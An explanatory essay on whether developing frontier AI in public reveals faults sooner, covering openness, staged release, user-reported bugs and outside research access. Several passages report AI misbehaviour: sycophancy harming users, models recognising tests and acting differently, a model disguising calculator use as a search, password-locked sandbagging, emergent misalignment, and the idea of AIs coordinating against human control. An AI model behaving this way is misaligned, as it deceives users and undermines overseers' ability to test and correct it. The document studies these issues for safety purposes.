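# Whether Developing Advanced AI in Public Reveals Problems Sooner, and the Case for Transparency among AI Developers

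## What open and private development mean

Openness is the degree to which outsiders can see or use an AI developer's models, code, methods, test results and plans. A company that builds advanced AI chooses whether to publish its methods, whether to offer the finished model to anyone or only to staff, and how much detail to give about its safety tests. Transparency, which is narrower, means disclosing information about a system or its developer. A company can be transparent about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

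Some people argue that developing AI systems in public reveals dangerous capabilities and faults sooner. Others answer that openness helps attackers and lets rivals catch up, and that these harms outweigh the benefit of earlier warning. Part of the disagreement is over the word "open", which can refer to half a dozen practices with different effects.

### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides their development into stages. Developers first collect and filter a vast body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a learning algorithm uses that data to adjust the model's weights, or parameters, which are the strengths of the connections inside its neural network. This takes weeks or months on tens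 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, alternating this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then add other software, such as filters for harmful requests, and deploy the model either externally to customers and the public or internally for the company's own work.

Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so the developer has no complete list of them. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2, an early language model trained only to predict the next word of web pages, could also answer questions, summarise and translate at a rudimentary level when prompted in the right way. Testing before release covers what the testers think of, under conditions they can set up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes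 an "evaluation gap" between test results and real tasks. Models mostly prove less useful in practice than on benchmarks, but GPT-2's unplanned skills show that a model can also do things nobody has looked for.

### What a developer can open

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions". He listed science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, and an organisation's goals and plans, and he judged most of these separately. He treated each dimension as a matter of degree, and pointed out that even the most open laboratory of the time could have gone further by installing always-on webcams and microphones.

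Bostrom considered sharing safety techniques "unambiguously good", so long as not too much else leaked out with them. He generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, because competitors who expect to gain from a project's success have less reason to cut corners. He thought openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare but might also spur a race. He was warier of publishing science and source code, which would leave the leading developer with less room to pause. That concern depended on timing, because code that a project publishes long before the dangerous stage will have spread widely by then anyway. The project could therefore start open and close later, though Bostrom noted that a project free to do so has not credibly promised to share the benefits.

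Bostrom's most useful observation about early warning is that foresight requires knowing a project's capabilities and plans, but not its code. If so, a company could give society much of the warning while withholding the means to copy the system. Bostrom offered this as preliminary analysis, without data.

He did not assess training data separately. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) explains that outsiders cannot properly study or modify a system with only its code and weights; they also need its documentation and training data. Many developers call a model "open" while withholding these, which critics call "open-washing".

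### Steps of access to the model

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) examines how developers released systems between 2018 and 2022 and distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A slightly simpler scale is enough to consider who could notice a fault.

| Step | Who can use the model | What outsiders can examine | Can the developer withdraw it? |
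|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Only what the company or its staff disclose | Yes |
| Selected users | Partners, testers, chosen customers | Whatever the terms allow, sometimes the full model | Mostly, though copies can leak |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | The model's answers; a programming interface (API) also allows large automated tests | Yes, and it can monitor use |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | The model's internals, and its behaviour after modification | No |
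| Fully open | Anyone with the hardware | All of that, plus training data, code and documentation | No |

A system can end up more open than its developer intended. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and someone leaked the weights within 12 days. Outsiders can also learn more from a restricted service than its owner publishes. Solaiman recounts that researchers worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API.

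Releasing a model more openly doesn't always mean more people will examine it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that the chips needed to run Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines cost at least $200,000, not including servers. Hosting companies lower this barrier by renting out access to such models. Still, a free chat page can let a great many people who could never run Llama themselves use a closed model, though they see only its answers and may not know what filters lie between them and the model.

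Internal deployment here means any use of a model for the developer's own work, even if the public can use the model too. Some researchers reserve the term for models that only the developer can use, but the wider definition is more useful here. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects the narrower one because outsiders have the same interest in how much autonomy a company gives a model, and what controls it applies, whether or not the model is public. Unreleased models are a separate category and pose an extra difficulty, because outsiders have few ways to judge what they can do.

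Releasing a model is also different from developing it in public, since a company can train in secret and then publish everything. BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers, came closer to public development with its language model BLOOM. More than 30 working groups worked in the open on everything from the dataset to the carbon footprint. The leading companies instead decide for themselves when to disclose and which step to take. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes giving that decision to regulators.

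### The early-warning argument in four links

The claim that openness reveals problems sooner, and that this reduces harm, depends on a chain of events:

1. Outsiders are exposed to the system, or at least to accurate information about it.
2. Somebody among them notices a problem.
3. That person reports it to someone who can act.
4. Correction is still possible when the report arrives.

The public can't find problems in the most dangerous models if companies never release them. A firm can use its strongest model for its own research and sell a weaker one, so the public examines only the weaker model. Employees' fears about unreleased models come from this possibility.

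Bostrom gave a good reason to want outsiders looking for problems. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking affects their judgments of safety more, and people without a stake in the project may correct it. But most users can't diagnose what they see. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares them to consumers faced with aviation software, who can't evaluate its safety directly. A sceptic can add that a competent internal team might have found the same fault, in which case public exposure gained nothing.

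Attackers are a concern at the reporting stage because a person who discovers a dangerous capability may prefer to use it rather than report it. An honest finder can publish the discovery, which informs attackers and defenders at the same time, or write privately to the developer and depend on the developer to take the report seriously.

Whether a problem can be corrected depends heavily on the level of access outsiders have to the model. The operator of a hosted service can retrain the model, add a filter or switch it off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Warning time is therefore critical. It is the interval between outsiders learning of a dangerous capability and that capability reaching people who would misuse it. If outsiders first learn of the capability by downloading the weights, the interval may be close to zero, because people who would misuse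 them can download them on the same day. Competition also makes correction less likely, since a developer with a rival close behind may be unwilling to stop for repairs.

The argument that public development reveals problems sooner seems strongest for faults that ordinary users encounter on a hosted service, and weakest for capabilities that cause harm the first time someone discovers them.

### OpenAI's founding case and the release of GPT-2

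OpenAI began as the best-known corporate advocate of openness. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would share any patents with the world and whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" (OpenAI, 2015). They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the announcement the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both include that wording, but the version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

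The statement does not explicitly argue that openness gives early warning of problems. Its reasons concern who benefits from AI. Elon Musk, a co-chair, added a reason about power, saying in a remark quoted by Bostrom that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". In private the founders were less committed to openness. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk in an email that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange during a legal fight with Musk. In the fuller text published by VentureBeat, Sutskever added that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

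In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper and a version about 8% of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI was open about capabilities and much of the science while keeping the model closed. It conceded that others could reproduce the work and said that it wanted to give the field more time to discuss the implications. In May it moved to what it called staged release, publishing a 355-million-parameter version that month, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

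Four research institutions studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI, so GPT-2 is a small test of what selected users can find when given access. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and demonstrated it for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which is not enough to rely on alone.

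The company also reported no strong evidence of misuse, while admitting that it could not be aware of every threat. The model may have been harmless, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused it unseen. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay mainly held back people who couldn't train such a model themselves. Critics at the time suspected a publicity stunt, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

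In 2025 OpenAI distanced itself from its cautious approach to GPT-2. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump. It wrote that people who expect such a jump treat today's systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. It now saw progress as continuous and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to learn from real use.

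Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the GPT-2 discussions and accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI shared lessons at each step, and that none of the caution depended on expecting a jump. He was more troubled by the burden of proof he saw in the post, under which a company keeps shipping unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

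The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account. They discuss concerns about disinformation, spam and publication norms but don't mention a leap to AGI, and the May update explains staged release as a way to give people time to assess each model. But his account simplifies the history a little, because the February announcement contained no schedule of stages, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. The history also can't settle the argument about burden of proof, because a precaution can be reasonable given the evidence at the time even if the danger never appears.

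### The turn to closed models

Solaiman found that after GPT-2, developers increasingly limited access to their language models, especially large companies with models of more than about six billion parameters. OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it also withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites both competition and safety as reasons. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong", and argued that nobody should open-source something as potent as AGI. Competition may have weighed more at the time. In an interview published by STVP (2024), a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, an OpenAI speaker said models were closed during a "competitive phase" and expected safety to become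 the main reason only as capabilities grew. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, however, went on to publish the weights of strong models.

In late 2026 the leading companies hold stronger models than they release. Some of this gap is a delay before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Staff apparently also had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Companies have reason to lengthen the delay, because a model that speeds up their own research is very valuable to them in-house, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 participants who answered clearly,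 half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public deployment. One predicted that companies would hold back their large base models and use them to train cheaper ones for customers.

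## How public use reveals faults that testing missed

When a company keeps a model in-house, only its staff and chosen testers can notice its faults. After release, thousands or millions of people use the model for purposes the testers never considered. They see far more of its behaviour, which raises the odds that somebody will report a fault, but they look at it much less carefully, which lowers those odds.

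### The chance of catching a rare fault

Suppose a fault turns up in a fraction p of conversations, independently each time. One conversation is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n conversations are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the fault appears at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An appearance gives no warning unless someone recognises it. Let r be the share of occurrences that someone recognises and reports. Each conversation then produces a report with probability rp, and the chance of at least one report is:

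1 − (1 − rp)^n

Testers who inspect every answer and know what to look for have an r close to 1. Ordinary users skim answers or ignore odd ones, so their r may be tiny. The table gives the results for a fault that occurs once in a million conversations.

| Trials (n) | Share recognised (r) | Expected reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 fully inspected tests | 1 | 0.01 | About 1% |
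| 10 million public conversations | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 10 million public conversations | 1 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 billion public conversations | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | About 63% |

Ten million public conversations are no better at revealing a fault than 10,000 careful tests if people recognise only one occurrence in a thousand. But enough traffic can make up for inattention. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day, so the last row of the table could describe less than a day's use.

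However, a fault may occur many times before anyone reports it. If each occurrence has probability r of being reported, the fault occurs 1/r times on average by the first report, including the reported occurrence. When r is 1 in 1,000, that is about a thousand times. This is tolerable for clumsy phrasing but much less so for bad medical advice.

Using a single p for every query is also a simplification. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability of producing the bad behaviour, which they estimate by sampling many answers to it. The chance that at least one of n queries goes wrong is then 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. Most of the risk tends to come from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and they found that these high probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86%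 of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten.

This method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will send after release. Often they don't, so the variety of users matters as well as their number. If a fault appears only in sessions left idle for an hour, and no test includes an idle session, p is zero in the tests and running more of them won't reveal it.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this coverage problem and two others. Testers choose prompts with known faults in mind, which biases their estimates, and models increasingly detect that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified conventional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real user traffic.

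As a remedy, OpenAI takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified these replays as tests about as rarely as it did real traffic. Across several GPT-5 models, the predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. A company can therefore get some of the benefit of public use before release, at least if it already has millions of users. But OpenAI couldn't expect to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so this method would probably miss the one-in-a-million fault in the table. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities the old model lacked.

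### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment rests on the view that AI progress is continuous. If each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, its faults should help predict the next one's, and a company can fix them while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI says that real use reveals threats that theory and laboratory tests miss, and that gradual release gives society time to adapt. It also admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a future model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might restrict the model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself.

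Ilya Sutskever moved some way towards this position after leaving OpenAI. His new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had planned a "straight shot", building superintelligence without first selling weaker products. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever still saw merit in staying out of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said he now placed more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans. He also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the question was what to release first.

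His main reason was that people, including most of those who work on AI, can't imagine powerful AI until they see it. Reading an essay about what an AI can do is very different from watching it do it. He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, rival companies would collaborate on safety and become "much more paranoid", and governments and the public would want to act.

This argument is about getting people to take the technology seriously and has little to do with finding faults. Patel compared AI with other kinds of engineering. He pointed out that aircraft now crash far less often per mile and that bugs in Linux are much harder to find than they were decades ago, and argued that this was mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever didn't adopt the comparison, but answered that gradualism would be part of any plan and that a superintelligence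 might itself learn on the job through trial and error.

The comparison is useful but leaves out some of what made those systems safer. Regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and investigators study any crashes afterwards. Anyone can read Linux's source code. Someone chatting with a hosted model has no access to its code and no investigator to examine its failures. Patel (2026) has since gone further in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, calling for companies to be required to release a model publicly before using it to build its successor.

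### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users exposing a fault involves an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people regardless of merit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

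Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities and behaviour, and the results "generally looked good". It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off about HH, but OpenAI followed the A/B results. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

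The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and some complained right away that it was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the rollout began.

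OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them, a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the fuller account, it conceded that its automated tests weren't broad or deep enough, its A/B tests lacked the right signals, and it should have listened to its expert testers. It promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to consider an opt-in trial for users who wanted to give feedback early.

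The two accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some felt the model was "slightly off". Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, public use confirmed a concern that testers had already raised and been overruled on. Better testing could also have confirmed it, since Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

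OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but the version it restored was also sycophantic. It went back to a version from late March, called GG, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering.

### Faults that users noticed first

Users also noticed problems with Claude before Anthropic's tests detected them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The earliest began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Users started complaining that month, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't investigate until late August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16%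 of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, though the fix took longer to reach some platforms.

At p = 0.8%, a thousand tests on the live servers would almost certainly have hit this fault, but it was hard to recognise. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the damage, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Each of the three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

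Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and users complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Later that month it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. In April an instruction to write more concisely hurt the quality of Claude's code.

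The idle-session bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one run only inside the company, made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic said afterwards that more of its staff would use the same version as the public. It also said that users who sent specific, reproducible examples had made the fixes possible. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

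A less serious fault lasted longer. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The company thought little of it until GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often. It then found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors with creatures in them. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, but the habit had spread to answers without it.

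By the time OpenAI understood the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which inherited the habit. Goblins are harmless, but the delay is worrying because a dangerous habit that spread through training the same way could also reach a later model before anyone traced it.

### A serious harm that public use was slow to reveal

In March 2025, a month before the HH update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress.

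The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March and died in April. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. It released GPT-5 the same month. Outside psychiatrists found the new model better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

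After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their condition, but the people at risk were not hard to find, since a random sample of 10,000 users would include about seven of them. Although hundreds of millions of people were using the product, the pattern took months to become clear because hardly anyone could see it. Each user saw only their own conversations, and someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to report it as a software fault.

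Some of OpenAI's staff had expected trouble years earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the company's language model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the harm had been foreseen.

### Faults that resist discovery

One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs occasually put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anyone can see this error, so every additional user raises the chance of a report. Other faults resist discovery, meaning that something about the fault itself keeps r close to zero however many people use the model, so more use is a poor way to find them.

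Concealment is the clearest cause. GPT-5.1 had a habit that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking": it used its web browser as a calculator but presented the action as a search, so users had little reason to suspect anything. OpenAI found the habit by analysing ChatGPT traffic, and later showed that auditing its simulated conversations would have caught it before release. However, some of this auditing depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI warns that it may fail if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. Real use has an advantage over testing when a model behaves well only if it suspects a test, because the model may misbehave more often with the public, which raises p, although somebody still has to recognise the misbehaviour.

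Usually only the developer can look for such patterns. OpenAI says that the most informative evidence about how models behave is often available only to the companies that built them, because users' conversations are private. A company can therefore discover a fault through public use without the public finding out, and what outside researchers can learn depends on the access they get.

Users may also like the fault. The flattery kept people in the GPT-4o trial coming back, so a larger trial measured the same way would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that the safer model was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Public feedback had helped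 remove the flattery in April, but six months later it was adding to the pressure to bring it back.

Harm that develops slowly is also harder to detect. The worst ChatGPT cases developed over weeks or months, and a single reply might have looked merely friendly. If harm takes a year to appear, the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. The detection formula also counts the first occurrence of a harm as a success if someone reports it, which is reasonable for software bugs but not for irreversible harm, such as that from a capability that could kill many people the first time someone uses it.

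Finally, a fault may appear only in work that the public never gives the model. To estimate how agents built on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with GPT-5.4 agents, which write code and use software tools. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories measured. Many outside programmers use such agents and might have noticed some of this, but they don't ask a model to help train its successor on a company's own systems. If a fault appears only in that kind of work, p is zero in public use, and increasing n won't reveal it.

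### Whether repeated release is a safety method

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued in *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023) that gradual release is "utterly empty as a safety measure", because repeatedly releasing a faulty product does not fix it. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and they test it on volunteers who have given informed consent, which ChatGPT's users did not give.

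Mizrahi is right that releasing a model does not by itself fix its faults. GPT-4o's flattery ended because OpenAI read the complaints and could withdraw the update. But "utterly empty" is too strong, since the complaints showed how bad the problem was. His comparison with drugs is consistent with this, because researchers keep studying a drug in larger populations after approval. The comparison is a better argument for adding stricter tests before release than for ignoring what happens afterwards.

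MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives one author's view, raises an objection that better monitoring can't resolve. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risk of extinction from AI. The piece argues that continuous progress can still be fast, since OpenAI itself expects AI to begin changing the world within a few years, and to change it more than the centuries since the 1500s have. It also argues that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. If an experiment might kill everyone, scientific uncertainty is a reason not to run it, and the company that wants to run it should have to show that it is safe.

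In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment of current models, with precautions, but thinks it works only if a company also uses it to learn when to stop releasing. He expects sudden changes at which existing safety measures stop working, so a run of harmless releases would be weak evidence that the next one is safe. He would also allow much bolder releases on hosted services than with open weights, because a company can switch off a service but can't recall weights it has released, which was why OpenAI was cautious about GPT-2.

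Much of this disagreement is about whether a recognisable warning would precede a disaster. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan assumes that it would, and that society can build up its defences as it meets stronger versions of each problem. The objection put to him is that powerful misaligned systems might coordinate to undermine human control, so people could not rely on some AIs to keep others in check. His assumption looks sound for faults that annoy people, such as GPT-4o's flattery or Claude Code's forgetfulness. But systems that coordinated against their users would have good reason to hide it, and even a serious problem that nobody is hiding can go unnoticed for a long time, as ChatGPT's mental health harms did.

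## What outside researchers find when they have access

ChatGPT's users missed some faults that nobody could have recognised from a single conversation. Researchers can do better because they know what to look for and can ask a model the same question thousands of times, compare it with a control, or study the network itself. Their findings depend on how much access the developer gives them.

### What each kind of access reveals

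*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a researcher can only send queries and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave each word. White-box access lets the researcher examine everything and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Companies sometimes mix these levels. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune models whose internals it keeps secret.

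Researchers can show that a model does something harmful just by querying it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a closed model is good enough for an "existence proof", a demonstration that some behaviour occurs. For example, UK AISI and CAISI, which test AI for the British and American governments, examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed, they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

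Queries are also enough when the problem is entirely in a model's answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform auditing tasks with different resources. One task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. With a large enough probe, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap between the groups can be at most 1. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

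A model's written reasoning can reveal things that its answer leaves out. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving bad advice. In its reasoning, the model sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Someone who saw only the advice would know it was wrong but not that the model had adopted a persona. Reasoning can also help researchers tell whether a model can't do a dangerous task or is refusing to.

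When a model hides abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging, fine-tuning can uncover them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in all of these models. The researchers warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities for reasons of its own.

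Other problems are visible only in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing an input. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that cheats an audit by returning a classifier's answer to a different question. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random fake answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the classifier's final answers scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. They did better when also given the raw score behind each answer and the activations from the network's hidden layers. In a separate test of lie detection in language models, 100 transcripts with activations from one hidden layer gave slightly better results (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without any (0.90).

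Training data can show where a fault came from, or whether a model passed a test only because the data included the answers. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to the API did not.

Researchers can often give an early warning with little access, because one clear example is usually enough. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder, since a test that doesn't find the ability may only mean that the researchers didn't have the right tools.

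### Bostrom's case for outside perspectives

Bostrom suggested that openness could improve AI safety more than effectiveness, even though secrecy keeps outside experts from helping with either. He argued that developers get little objective feedback on safety, so groupthink about it can last longer, and that outsiders can correct this wishful thinking. He compared this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists offered a view from outside the group doing the research. He also thought outsiders might be more willing than a company's staff to work on safety, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it.

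Bostrom also saw weaknesses in this argument. Outsiders may prefer to make systems more powerful because that is more fun or shows off their skill better. They could even dilute an unusually conscientious developer's focus on safety, though he added that most groups probably think they are unusually conscientious whether or not they are. People have also used even ordinary API access for purposes other than safety research, such as reverse-engineering models, extracting training data, bypassing safeguards and training rival models on the answers.

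The balance probably depends on the kind of access. Published weights help product builders at least as much as they help safety researchers. What Charnock and colleagues call structured access is much less useful to a rival, because researchers can read activations through an interface but can't copy the weights.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wrote that "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." He argued that medicine, aviation and engineering progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, but that universities now have almost no access to the most advanced AI. He proposed a research commons with public and philanthropic money, large-scale computing and access to state-of-the-art models.

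Konwinski's argument supports letting more qualified people look for errors. Whether they could correct those errors is less clear, since only the developer can fix a hosted model. He also concedes that a commons would have less money than the largest companies. If it had to work mainly on its own weaker models, its value for safety would depend on whether the results also held for the strongest models.

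In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), Eiras, Petrov and colleagues argued that open models would reduce existential risk by helping alignment research and preserving a balance of power, though they admitted that debate about AGI was highly speculative.

### Problems that independent researchers found first

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

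Wang and colleagues at OpenAI credited Betley's team, reproduced the result and found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They also found a pattern in the activations of every misaligned model they examined, which they named the "toxic persona" feature. They could sometimes use it to predict misalignment before their tests of the model's answers detected any, so they proposed using such features as an early warning. Further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

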